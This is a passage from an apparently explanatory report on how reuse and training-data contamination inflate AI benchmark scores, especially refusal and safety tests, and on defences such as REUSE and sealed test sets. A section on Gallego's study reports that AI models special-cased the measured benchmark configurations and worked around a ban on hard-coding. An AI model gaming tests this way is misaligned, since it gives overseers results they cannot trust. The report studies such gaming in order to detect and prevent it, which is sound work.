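The Ladder also requires agreement on what "best" means. A safety report may list results for biological weapons, hacking, self-harm, fraud and refusals of harmless questions, and readers can reasonably weight these differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that must report the best model under any weighting of their criteria.

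Suppose three models are tested in turn on two categories. The first has failure rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. If the categories are weighted equally, only the second model improves on the first, and the third reveals nothing new. If users may choose the weights, the third model also sets a record, because it is the best for anyone who cares only about the second category. With more categories, more models can lead under some weighting, and each new leader gives the developer more information about the hidden items.

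Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the largest possible number of such successive leaders, each ahead by a fixed margin. It can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For any fixed number of criteria, the test set size needed for k submissions grows with log k, as it does with a single score. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the size needed grows with √k, and the leaderboard is as hard to protect as a system that answers arbitrary adaptive queries. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, though the actual test set sizes also depend on constants that the theory doesn't determine.

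Hiding the scores doesn't solve this problem. Even if the evaluator names only the winner under each weighting, a developer can submit a model whose performance on the hidden items is unknown alongside one whose performance is known, see which wins, and repeat such comparisons to narrow down the unknown performance.

To measure the effect, Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They took two real models with complementary weaknesses and created thousands of "routers", each using a random rule to choose which model answered each question. They then combined promising routers by majority vote. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score.

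A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused items but not on held-out ones. Pareto feedback produced a false winner in 95% of trials on average, and scalar feedback in 49%. The difference varied greatly between benchmarks, with rates of 99% and 1% on HELM Lite but 88% and 76% on LiveBench. No final router ranked first on the held-out items.

Scalar feedback in this experiment protected less well than the Ladder because any new best score counted, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a percentage point, the false-winner rate on the HELM Capabilities benchmark was 67% with Pareto feedback and 8% with scalar feedback. Larger margins lowered the rates further but can also hide real improvements.

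The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. A safety team that compares twenty models a year makes far fewer, and Allouah and Duchi don't establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But an automated research system could reach those numbers quickly. Safety reports can also have enough categories for the theory to matter. In a simulation with 4,096 submissions and 2,000 test items, 36 criteria were enough to reveal the chance error of every random submission, and changing the weights made the largest errors more than four times as big as they were under a single fixed weighting.

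The proposed defence, Frontier Ladder, stores a list of category profiles and checks whether a new model would beat everything on the list by a margin under at least one permitted weighting. If so, it adds noise to the model's profile and stores it. It answers all requests from this list. It has to consider every permitted weighting because a model that does poorly under the one currently requested may be the best under a later one. The noise and the noisy comparisons come from the same privacy techniques as Thresholdout. Frontier Ladder achieves roughly the best possible growth rates, but its bound contains an unspecified constant, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate how many items a real test needs.

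Restricting the comparisons is simpler. If the leaderboard compares models on one category at a time, each category can produce only a limited number of clear records. With ten categories and a margin of 5 points, there can be at most 201 successive leaders, however many models people submit. An evaluator could also require a model to pass every category and report only the overall verdict. This reveals one bit per test, however many categories there are. Unlike with an average, a good result on fraud can't make up for a bad one on biological weapons, but a developer whose model fails doesn't learn which category to fix.

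### REUSE

Sun and colleagues built REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution) around such verdicts. In each round, a self-improving AI system proposes K candidate modifications, and REUSE compares each with the current version on a fixed evaluation set. REUSE reports to the system only which candidate, if any, replaces the current version, not scores or results for individual items.

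For a pass/fail test, REUSE counts the items that only the candidate passes (n₊) and those that only the current version passes (n₋). If the two versions were equally good, each of these items would be equally likely to fall in either count. The p-value is therefore the probability of getting at least n₊ heads in n₊ + n₋ fair coin tosses.

REUSE then sets a limit for this p-value that accounts for every history that could have led to the comparison. If p promotions have occurred in the first t − 1 rounds, there are C(t−1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which they happened and K^p ways to choose the promoted candidates. With an overall error level α, each comparison in round t gets an allowance of

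δ = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)].

Part of this allowance goes to the promotion test and the rest to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. The allowances for all possible rounds, histories and candidates sum to at most α, so with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

The refusal example shows how strict this becomes. Suppose α is 0.05, with one candidate per round and half of each allowance used for the promotion test. In the first round, the p-value must be at most 0.00625. A new model that gains twenty refusals and loses none has a p-value of about one in a million and passes. A model that gains 43 and loses 23 has a p-value of about 0.009 and fails, although its score rises by the same 4 points. By round 20, after three promotions, the limit has fallen to about three in a billion, and a model with no losses would need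 at least 29 gains to pass.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in the classification experiment described earlier. With 2,000 evaluation items, none of REUSE's 97 promotions were false, compared with 89 of 429 (20.7%) for the worst competing method. REUSE's final programs gained 7.02 points in accuracy, about as much as always adopting the best-scoring candidate and far more than with the standard correction. With 10,000 items, REUSE's advantage over the correction mostly disappeared, with gains of 7.19 points against 6.90.

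Part of this result comes from a separate development set of 20,000 examples, which REUSE used to screen candidates. In a follow-up experiment, it consulted the evaluation set only about four times in each 200-round run. In a variant that tested one candidate on the evaluation set in every round, REUSE still made no false promotions, but with 2,000 items it made only about one promotion per run instead of three. A safety team with a few hundred expert-written requests in total can't set aside a development set of that size.

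The final test on the evaluation set did catch bad candidates that screening missed. When Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and relaxed the screening, REUSE rejected all nine harmful or useless candidates that reached the final test. Without that test, the same procedure promoted six such candidates in ten runs.

REUSE also keeps a running lower bound on the total improvement, which auditors can inspect but the system can't access. In the follow-up experiment, this bound averaged 0.74 points, while the measured improvement was 6.38. The bound is valid but very conservative, so it would help little in deciding whether a model has reached a particular safety threshold.

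### A sealed set used once

An evaluator can avoid these mechanisms with a single-use sealed set of new items, which stay hidden until the model is final and inform only one decision. The development team has had no feedback from these items, so the model can't depend on them and ordinary confidence intervals apply. After the decision, the evaluator can release every item and reply for the team to use in development.

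Kaggle ranks submissions on a public leaderboard during a competition and uses separate hidden items for the final ranking. A safety team could likewise test as often as it wants on one set of requests and keep another for the release decision.

The table compares the mechanisms for 100 adaptive tests, with a tolerance of 10 points and a 5% chance of any larger error. The figures come from the proved bounds, and real performance may be much better.

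| Approach | What the developer learns | Items needed | Main drawback for safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout, B = 10 | That the holdout set agrees, or a noisy holdout score | 13.8 million | Needs far more items than safety tests have |
| SparseValidate, B = 10 | Yes or no | 1,950 | Gives no score |
| Ladder | The best score so far | 34,000 | Hides deterioration |
| Frontier Ladder | The best score so far under a chosen weighting | Not calculable from the published bound | Complex, with unknown practical cost |
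| REUSE | Which candidate, if any, to adopt | Depends on the size of the improvement | Becomes stricter as rounds and promotions accumulate |
| A new sealed set for each test | Everything, after the decision | 41,500 (100 sets of 415) | Someone has to write new items |

Thresholdout's guarantee needs fewer items than new sealed sets only after about 32,000 tests. The Ladder needs slightly fewer items than 100 sealed sets, but it gives an accurate score only for the best model, while the sealed sets give one for every model. SparseValidate needs far fewer items than Thresholdout or the Ladder, but it gives only yes-or-no answers.

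Few developers need 100 final verdicts. A developer that makes four release decisions a year could use four sealed sets of 500 requests, or 2,000 requests in total. Writing these requests may still be expensive, especially if they require expertise in biology or hacking. Scores vary between sets because the items differ, so the evaluator should run both the previous release and the new one on each new set and compare them item by item.

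A sealed set can also be reused after a few failures if the evaluator reveals only whether the model passed. Suppose the team changes the model after each failure and stops testing at the first pass. Every earlier attempt must then have failed, so each new model is the one the team would have built after that many failures on any set of items. Ten attempts on 500 items therefore have an error bound of 7.7 points, the same as for ten models chosen in advance, compared with 6.1 for a single attempt. This procedure is SparseValidate with a budget of one "yes". The bound no longer applies if anyone tells the team how close the model came or which requests it answered.

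None of the papers that introduced these mechanisms reports a safety evaluator using one. Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on synthetic data, and Blum and Hardt replayed a finished contest. Allouah and Duchi used general capability benchmarks, and Sun and colleagues list safety metrics as future work. Anthropic judges Claude's alignment fixes partly on evaluations that Claude has not seen. This is closer to using a sealed set, though the evaluations would no longer be sealed if their results guided the next round of fixes.

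## How much overfitting from reuse has been observed

Researchers have reused ordinary test sets for years without any of these mechanisms, so we can compare the worst-case theory with what has happened in practice. On large public benchmarks, reuse has rarely inflated scores by more than about a percentage point. The evidence is less reassuring for small tests, for developers who can publish the best of many results, and for automated searches that can fit a program to the test.

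### New test sets for old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs on which researchers competed for most of the 2010s, often tuning their models on the test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They used the same image sources and labelling instructions to collect 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

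Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − R) + (R − R′) + (R′ − new score),

where R is the model's true accuracy on the population behind the old test, and R′ its true accuracy on the population behind the new one. Adaptive overfitting would appear in the first bracket. The second is positive if the new images are harder. The third is sampling error, which was only about a point.

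Later models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. If overfitting had caused the drops, they should have lost the most, because their designers had seen more results from the old tests. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weaker ones fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed. This is roughly what we would expect if the new images were harder by the same amount for every model, since the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points when a model is near 100%. When converted to positions on a normal curve, the accuracies of those two CIFAR-10 models both fell by about 0.45 standard deviations.

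Recht and colleagues also showed how easily a test set's difficulty can shift. They asked crowd workers which candidate images showed a given object. On a new ImageNet test set made of the images workers selected most often, models scored an average of 2.1 points higher than on the original. On the main version, which was meant to match the original's selection rates, they scored 11.8 points lower. All the images had correct labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that the matching procedure was biased. Correcting for this left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

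Neither study rules out a small inflation that affects all models equally, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. Adding two points to every model's score would not change the ranking or the slope. That would be harmless on a leaderboard, but it would mislead a safety team that compares a score with a fixed threshold of 94%.

### Kaggle competitions

A rebuilt test set may differ in difficulty from the original, which makes overfitting hard to isolate. Kaggle competitions mostly avoid this problem because they usually split a single test set at random into public items and private items, with the private items deciding the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 competitions.

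The 34 competitions scored by accuracy showed little overfitting. In most of them, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points, and the differences were as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. One hadn't split its items at random, one had drawn about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three each had a small public or private set, of 90, 100 and 209 items.

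The best submissions showed slightly stronger signs of overfitting. Among the top 10% of entries in the four largest competitions, public and private scores differed by about a point at most, and in one of the four the private scores were higher. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top entries and least common among teams' first submissions, which is what mild adaptive overfitting would produce. This isn't proof, because the calculation treated submissions as independent, and many probably came from similar models.

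Far less overfitting has been observed than the theory allows. In the speech-recognition competition where the top entries did slightly better on the private items, teams made 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public items. If those items had been yes/no questions, the majority-vote attack could have scored nearly 99% with that many submissions and no skill. However, no single team made all those submissions, and an attacker needs to know which answers earned each score.

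### Why reuse did so little damage

Models resemble one another, which may be part of the reason. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. With error rates μ₁ and μ₂ and unrelated mistakes, two models would agree on a share

μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

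of the images, which averaged 62% for these models. The actual average was 85%. If models make the same mistakes, a sample that happens to flatter one of them flatters the others too, so picking among them gains less.

The measured benefit of model similarity is modest. For models fixed in advance, accounting for similarity let Mania and colleagues test about four times as many with the same guarantee. On 500 items, testing 80 models instead of 20 raises the ordinary error bound by less than a percentage point. Their result for adaptive choices could be much stronger, but it requires similarity among all the models a developer might have built, and nobody can observe those. High agreement is also weak evidence of similarity on a safety test, because two chatbots that each refuse 95% of requests would agree on 90.5% of them even if their failures were independent.

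ImageNet's 1,000 possible labels also limit overfitting. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with m equally likely labels, the accuracy gain from k queries on n items is at most on the order of √(k/(nm)), up to logarithmic factors, when k is small relative to n/m. The paper's best deliberate attack on ImageNet gained about 3 percentage points from 5,000 queries, even though it used a good model to narrow down the likely labels. On the same number of yes/no items, a majority-vote attack would gain about 10. A refusal test has only two outcomes, so it gets the least protection of this kind.

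Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may be following the Ladder without knowing it, by building only on clear improvements. Recht and colleagues found little evidence favoring this explanation over the similarity of models. Bertran and colleagues tested a related idea on AI agents that searched for good models in eight machine-learning tasks. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well on separate data as agents that saw exact scores. So the agents didn't need exact scores to make progress, but this doesn't show that human researchers ignore them. The agents also counted any improvement as a success, whereas the Ladder requires a minimum improvement.

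With such limited feedback, Bertran and colleagues could also guarantee how close the scores are to true accuracy. For 50 attempts, seven improvements and 5,000 items, their basic formula puts the score of the last improvement within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. With 500 items, the margin is 14.9 points.

The remaining explanation is that successful changes can be described briefly. A researcher may look at thousands of scores and end up with a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. In the short-prompt experiment by Bertran and colleagues, the second agent, which had only the training data and a 32-token prompt, matched the first at 38 of 41 checkpoints. New agents without a prompt only matched the first agent's opening attempt, so the strategy did come through the prompt.

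They then tried to make the explanation fail by giving agents the validation items and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data. New agents with 128-token prompts reproduced none of these 38 results, but reproduced 58 of the other 64.

This is the best-supported of the four explanations, but the experiment was too coarse for safety scores. A new agent counted as matching if its score was no more than 5% worse in relative terms. For a score of 95%, that allows a shortfall of nearly 5 points, which is more than the difference between the two chatbots in the refusal example. The formal guarantee for a short prompt is also weak, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it allows an error of 19 points for a 32-token prompt and 5,000 test items. Some ways of improving a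 refusal score, such as writing a separate rule for each failed request, have no short description.

### Tuning directly on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning hyperparameters on the test set, which breaks the textbook rule. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. In each run, the researchers drew a new split of the data and trained a model with each of 30 random combinations of settings. They then picked the combination with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compared the test scores of the two. They trained 36,000 models in all.

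Choosing on the test set raised scores by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10. On MRPC, a small test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. Much of the difference comes from how often the two methods agreed. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, choosing on the test set gained nothing, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. On MRPC, it gained nothing in only 13% of runs. The CIFAR-10 gain disappeared when the researchers tested the chosen models on one of the new test sets from Recht and colleagues.

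The rankings barely changed, with only two pairs of neighbouring models swapping places across five benchmarks of eight models each. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is relatively benign if everyone does it and reports it openly. That conclusion is fair for rankings but doesn't carry over to decision thresholds, because a model with a true refusal rate of 93% would pass a 94% threshold with a gain of the size seen on MRPC.

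The experiment was also a mild form of reuse, because random search doesn't learn from earlier scores and each gain comes from a single search with 30 attempts. Fregonara and colleagues note that methods that do learn from earlier scores could overfit more, and that their experiment doesn't measure the overfitting that builds up when many groups use the same test for years.

### Publishing the best of many variants

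Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard operated by LMArena, compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

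As with the twenty checkpoints, the highest of several ratings is too high on average, even if nobody makes adaptive choices. The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation but give conflicting figures of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of quality among the variants. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

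Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena answers that the confidence intervals overlap, and the difference is indeed consistent with chance, at about 1.1 standard errors. But a provider that may choose which score to publish can exploit chance differences. Each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's lower estimate, a gain of 11 points from 50 variants, is consistent with the same calculation. The best of 50 equally good variants would score about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, so that gain implies a standard error of about 5 points, as we would expect with more votes.

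Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product. They also disagree about whether the policy was secret. LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024 and any provider may test variants if there is capacity. It also says helping providers find their best model is a legitimate use of a benchmark, which is true but doesn't make the winner's score accurate. The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's earlier statements for not addressing the main complaint, that providers could publish their highest score and quietly withdraw the rest.

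LMArena has since said that it will mark a model's score as provisional if the provider tested more than ten variants in parallel. The score will stay provisional until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. This is a sensible remedy for a test that gets new data every day, but a frozen refusal test gets no new data. A model that scored highest partly by luck therefore keeps its inflated score until someone writes new items.

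Another disputed result bears more directly on safety tests. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a benchmark called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard isn't the Arena, since it consists of 500 fixed items graded by a language model. That is a good objection to a claim about Arena ratings, but many safety tests are built in much the same way as ArenaHard.

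### Programs that recognise the benchmark

The strongest evidence of harm comes from automated search. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up GPU programs. In each round, the model revised the current program, and the harness measured it on a few fixed configurations, such as particular input sizes. The harness reported each speed to the model and kept the new version if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final program on a configuration that the search had never measured.

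The search produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the originals on the measured configurations. Sixteen of them, or 30%, failed to carry the gain over to the new configuration. Nobody had told the models to game the test. Gallego examined each failure:

- Nine programs were tuned to the measured configurations and slow on others, usually because they checked which configuration they were running on. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for one parameter value, with a note calling it "the benchmark case". The program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but 10% slower on the new one.
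- Two gave wrong results on the new configuration. One of these had been 36 times as fast on the measured ones.
- Three used a general strategy that suited the measured data and not the new data.
- Two were genuine improvements that couldn't show a gain because the new configuration was already running at the hardware's limit.

Without the last two, the rate is 14 in 53, or 26%. It could also be too low, because three of the task descriptions accidentally revealed the hidden configuration, and some models wrote a special case for it and passed. When Gallego removed that information and repeated the searches, those special cases disappeared, and one program that had been 2.3 times as fast on the hidden configuration became slower than the original.

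These rates are imprecise because Gallego used one type of chip and ran most combinations of model and task only once. When three searches were repeated, one didn't find its faster program again, and another again produced a program tuned to the benchmark, but in a different way. Unlike overfitting from accumulated lucky scores, this kind arises because each task has about three measured configurations, so a program can treat each as a special case, and the search rewards it for doing so. Forbidding this in the instructions didn't help much. One task description banned hard-coding configuration values, so the program read the value at run time and branched on it.

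### Small tests, high scores and automated agents

None of these studies measured overfitting on a safety test. The closest task was one of the eight used by Bertran and colleagues, in which agents trained a model to predict which replies people prefer, using data from work on helpful and harmless assistants. Any conclusion about refusal tests must therefore be inferred from other kinds of test.

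The small size of many safety tests is the clearest reason for caution. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, but many safety tests have a few hundred. At a refusal rate of 95%, the standard error is 0.2 points on 10,000 items and 1 point on 500. All else being equal, a search that gains 0.2 points by luck on the larger test would gain about 0.9 on the smaller one.

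Reuse causes a smaller error in percentage points when scores are near 100%, and Mania and colleagues note that higher accuracy therefore allows more reuse. But safety depends on the number of failures, which a small error can change by a large proportion. Suppose a model always refuses 450 of the 500 requests. The other 50 are borderline, and each minor variant of its filter refuses a random half of them. The true score is 95%, with 25 failures, but the best of twenty variants will have about 18. The score rises by only 1.3 points, while the reported number of harmful replies falls by more than a quarter. Changing the test items can also have this effect. On the new images, the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell by 2.9 points and its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

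The evidence on whether commercial stakes increase overfitting is mixed. Almost all of Kaggle's large gaps were in class exercises rather than in featured competitions with prize money. But the prizes depended on the private items, so competitors who overfitted to the public ones only hurt themselves. A developer that publishes its score on a reused safety test faces no such penalty, and the Arena case shows that companies do test many variants when they can. Nobody has established how many variants developers try on their own safety tests before they report a score. Developers also have reason to want accurate results, since an unsafe product can harm their customers and their reputation.

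Automated agents overfitted in only one of the two studies, which suggests that the conditions matter more than the automation. In the ordinary runs by Bertran and colleagues, agents tried up to several hundred times without visible overfitting, but they saw only scores, from validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. Gallego's models received detailed results from a handful of configurations, and their programs could read which configuration they were running on. A safety team that lets an agent improve a filter against 500 requests could get either result. An agent that sees only a pass or a fail has little to overfit to, but one that reads the failed requests and writes the filter's code can add a special case for each request, as Gallego's models did for their configurations.

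A team that suspects overfitting can test its model on new requests of the same kind, but a small test can easily miss the overfitting. Suppose reuse has inflated a score on 500 requests by 2 points. With 500 new requests, the difference would be statistically significant less than a third of the time. Even with unlimited new requests, it would be significant only about half the time, because the old score is uncertain by a point. Finding no significant difference would therefore be poor evidence that the old test is still sound. For a release decision, the team should rely on the score from the new requests, which is a fair estimate whether or not the old one was inflated.

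## When test items reach the training data

New requests can also reveal score inflation caused by contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Adaptive overfitting occurs when developers see scores and use them to decide what to keep. Contamination doesn't require this feedback, so it can happen before anyone has looked at a score.

Test reuse and training-data contamination can each occur without the other. Suppose an outside laboratory keeps a set of 500 harmful requests on its own machines and tells a developer only the refusal rate. The developer tries forty versions of a filter and keeps every change that raises the rate. The final score is too high, even though none of the requests has entered the training data. Now suppose the laboratory posts the requests online with examples of good refusals. A second developer's crawler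 collects the page, and the model trains on it. The score may still be too high, even if the developer runs the test only once, on the finished model.

Contamination and adaptive overfitting also require different remedies. The Ladder and similar mechanisms limit what developers learn from scores, which does not help if the model has already trained on the items. Hiding the items prevents contamination but does not reduce adaptive overfitting.

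### Degrees of exposure

How far exposure inflates a score depends on what the model saw and on the kind of test.

| Training data contain | Test of dangerous biology knowledge | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact items with answers | A question with the correct option marked | A request followed by a refusal |
| Items without answers | The question alone | A bare list of the requests |
| Paraphrases | The question reworded or translated, with its answer | The request reworded, followed by a refusal |
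| Discussion of the test | A post explaining why models miss question 12 | A paper that describes the categories and quotes a few requests |
| The same kind of task | A biology textbook | Other harmful requests followed by refusals |

The first three rows meet the definition and the last does not. Discussion of a test is a borderline case, and whether it counts depends on how much of the test it reveals.

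Every item on a refusal test has the same correct answer, so a model learns little from seeing the requests alone, except perhaps that those particular requests belong to a test. Contamination of a refusal test makes a model look safer than it is, which could lead a developer to release it without safeguards it needs, whereas contamination of a biology test makes a model look more dangerous than it is and could lead to unnecessary safeguards.

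### Training on prompts that resemble a benchmark

The definition is hardest to apply to safety training. Developers commonly train models on harmful requests followed by refusals, and a developer who knows a public benchmark well may write training requests that resemble it. The example below uses invented refusal rates for a model that refuses 85% of a benchmark's requests and is then trained further in one of three ways. It shows which measurements would distinguish the three cases.

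| Added training data | Benchmark | New requests in the same style | Same harms in other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Ten rewordings of each benchmark request | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| New requests in the benchmark's style | 97% | 96% | 82% |
| New requests in many styles | 97% | 96% | 94% |

Reworded test items are close copies of the originals, so the developer who trained on them has contaminated the test, whatever the intention. The score overstates the refusal rate for new requests of the same kind by 10 points.

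The developer who wrote new requests in the benchmark's style has taught the model behavior that extends to other requests in that style, so the 97% is close to the true rate for them. The figure is misleading if the developer presents it as evidence about harmful requests in general, because many of those look nothing like a single blunt sentence in English.

Training on many styles of request teaches the intended behaviour, so it would be odd to fault a developer because some training examples resemble test items. Developers shouldn't have to leave phishing out of their safety training just because a benchmark includes it.

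Asking for the other two columns seems more practical than a stricter rule, under which anyone who writes training data after reading a benchmark can no longer use it as a holdout set. It also avoids having to judge anyone's motives. The stricter rule has some merit, because a person who has read 500 requests will probably echo some of them without noticing. But it would disqualify every well-known benchmark, since the people who do safety training have usually read them.

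### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented recent case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real problem reported and fixed in one of twelve open-source projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 and used it to track coding ability, one of the capabilities it monitors under its safety framework. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same, giving its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

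One reason was that many tasks were unfair. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Most often, the tests required a detail that was missing from the task description. In one case they required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

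If all 82 tasks were impossible to solve from their descriptions alone, a model that knew nothing else about them could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month improvement in the best score. OpenAI describes only one of them in detail, so we can't tell how many the model solved from memory.

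The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could see the reference fix and change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and when the evidence of contamination was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of both the task and the fix.

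This is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't measure how many points exposure added. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered. It reports evidence that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, because they knew what the description left out. Unfair tests therefore increased the effect of exposure, because they lowered the scores of models that had to work from the description, while a model that remembered the fix could still pass.

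The "edit_only" case falls outside the strict definition of contamination. GPT-5.2's reasoning drew on Django's release notes, which are neither a test item nor a copy of one, and a programmer who follows Django might know the same fact. The score is still misleading, because readers take it to measure how well a model repairs unfamiliar code, and here it partly measured knowledge of what the Django developers had done.

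OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. A later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken, so low contamination evidently does not guarantee sound tasks.

We have to infer whether refusal tests have a contamination problem of similar size. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and lists contamination among the well-known machine learning problems that safety benchmarks should take into account. It recommends checking for contamination, tracking how long a test stays valid and designing items that resist leaking. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they do not cover.

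### How to look for contamination

Developers can search their training data for test items, commonly by looking for any run of, say, thirteen consecutive words from an item. This finds copies but misses paraphrases. "Write a phishing e-mail to hospital staff that looks like it comes from the IT department" and "Draft a message from hospital IT that tricks nurses into giving up their passwords" ask for much the same thing but have no two consecutive words in common. Some harmful requests are also shorter than thirteen words, and searching for shorter runs produces many coincidental matches.

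Paraphrased test items can enter the training data unintentionally. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the training mix included synthetic data generated by other models. If one of those models had memorised a benchmark, it could have reproduced its items in different words, and a word-for-word search would probably miss them. Outsiders can rarely search the training data at all, because developers don't publish it.

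A canary string makes the search easier. The test's authors put the same long random string in every file that contains test items, and developers discard any document that includes it. Outsiders can also ask a finished model to complete the string, which it could not plausibly do unless the string was in its training data. OpenAI urges developers to filter strictly by canary strings, but this works only when people copy the string along with the items. Someone who quotes ten requests in a forum post will probably leave it out. Asking the model to complete the string is also inconclusive, because the model may have learned the string from a page that contained no items, or been trained on the items without learning the string.

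Evaluators can question a model to see whether it recalls test items, as OpenAI did, without access to the training data. This works better for coding tasks than for refusal tests, because a model trained to refuse may decline to repeat a harmful request even if it remembers the exact wording. For both kinds of test, a failure to recall an item is weak evidence that the item was absent from the training data, since a different question might have prompted the model to recall it.

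The remaining method is to write new test items by the same procedure as the originals and check whether the model scores lower on them. An early example is GSM1k, a set of arithmetic problems that researchers wrote in 2024 to match the public benchmark GSM8k. Several families of models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Those models are long out of date, but the design is still useful.

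Its main weakness is that the twin may simply be harder, as happened with the new ImageNet images. A reference model that can't have seen the original items helps to correct for this. If M is the model under suspicion and R the reference model, the evaluators calculate

D = [old(M) − twin(M)] − [old(R) − twin(R)].

Suppose M refuses 95% of the old requests and 90% of the twins, and R refuses 91% and 89%. M's score is 5 points lower on the twins and R's is 2 points lower, so D is 3 points. With 500 requests in each set, and treating all four scores as independent, the standard error of D is 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 8. The evaluators would need nearly 1,400 requests in each set for a D of 3 points to be statistically significant. D is also only approximate when scores are near 100%, because the same extra difficulty lowers a score by fewer points there.

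Release dates help in choosing R. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.1, so a request first written in August 2026 is very unlikely to be in its training data.

A positive D can come from contamination or adaptive overfitting, since both make the old score too high. If M's developer never tested on the old items, contamination is the more likely explanation. A D near zero doesn't rule out contamination, because the twin's writers may have unconsciously rewritten the old requests, in which case exposure to those requests would raise both scores.

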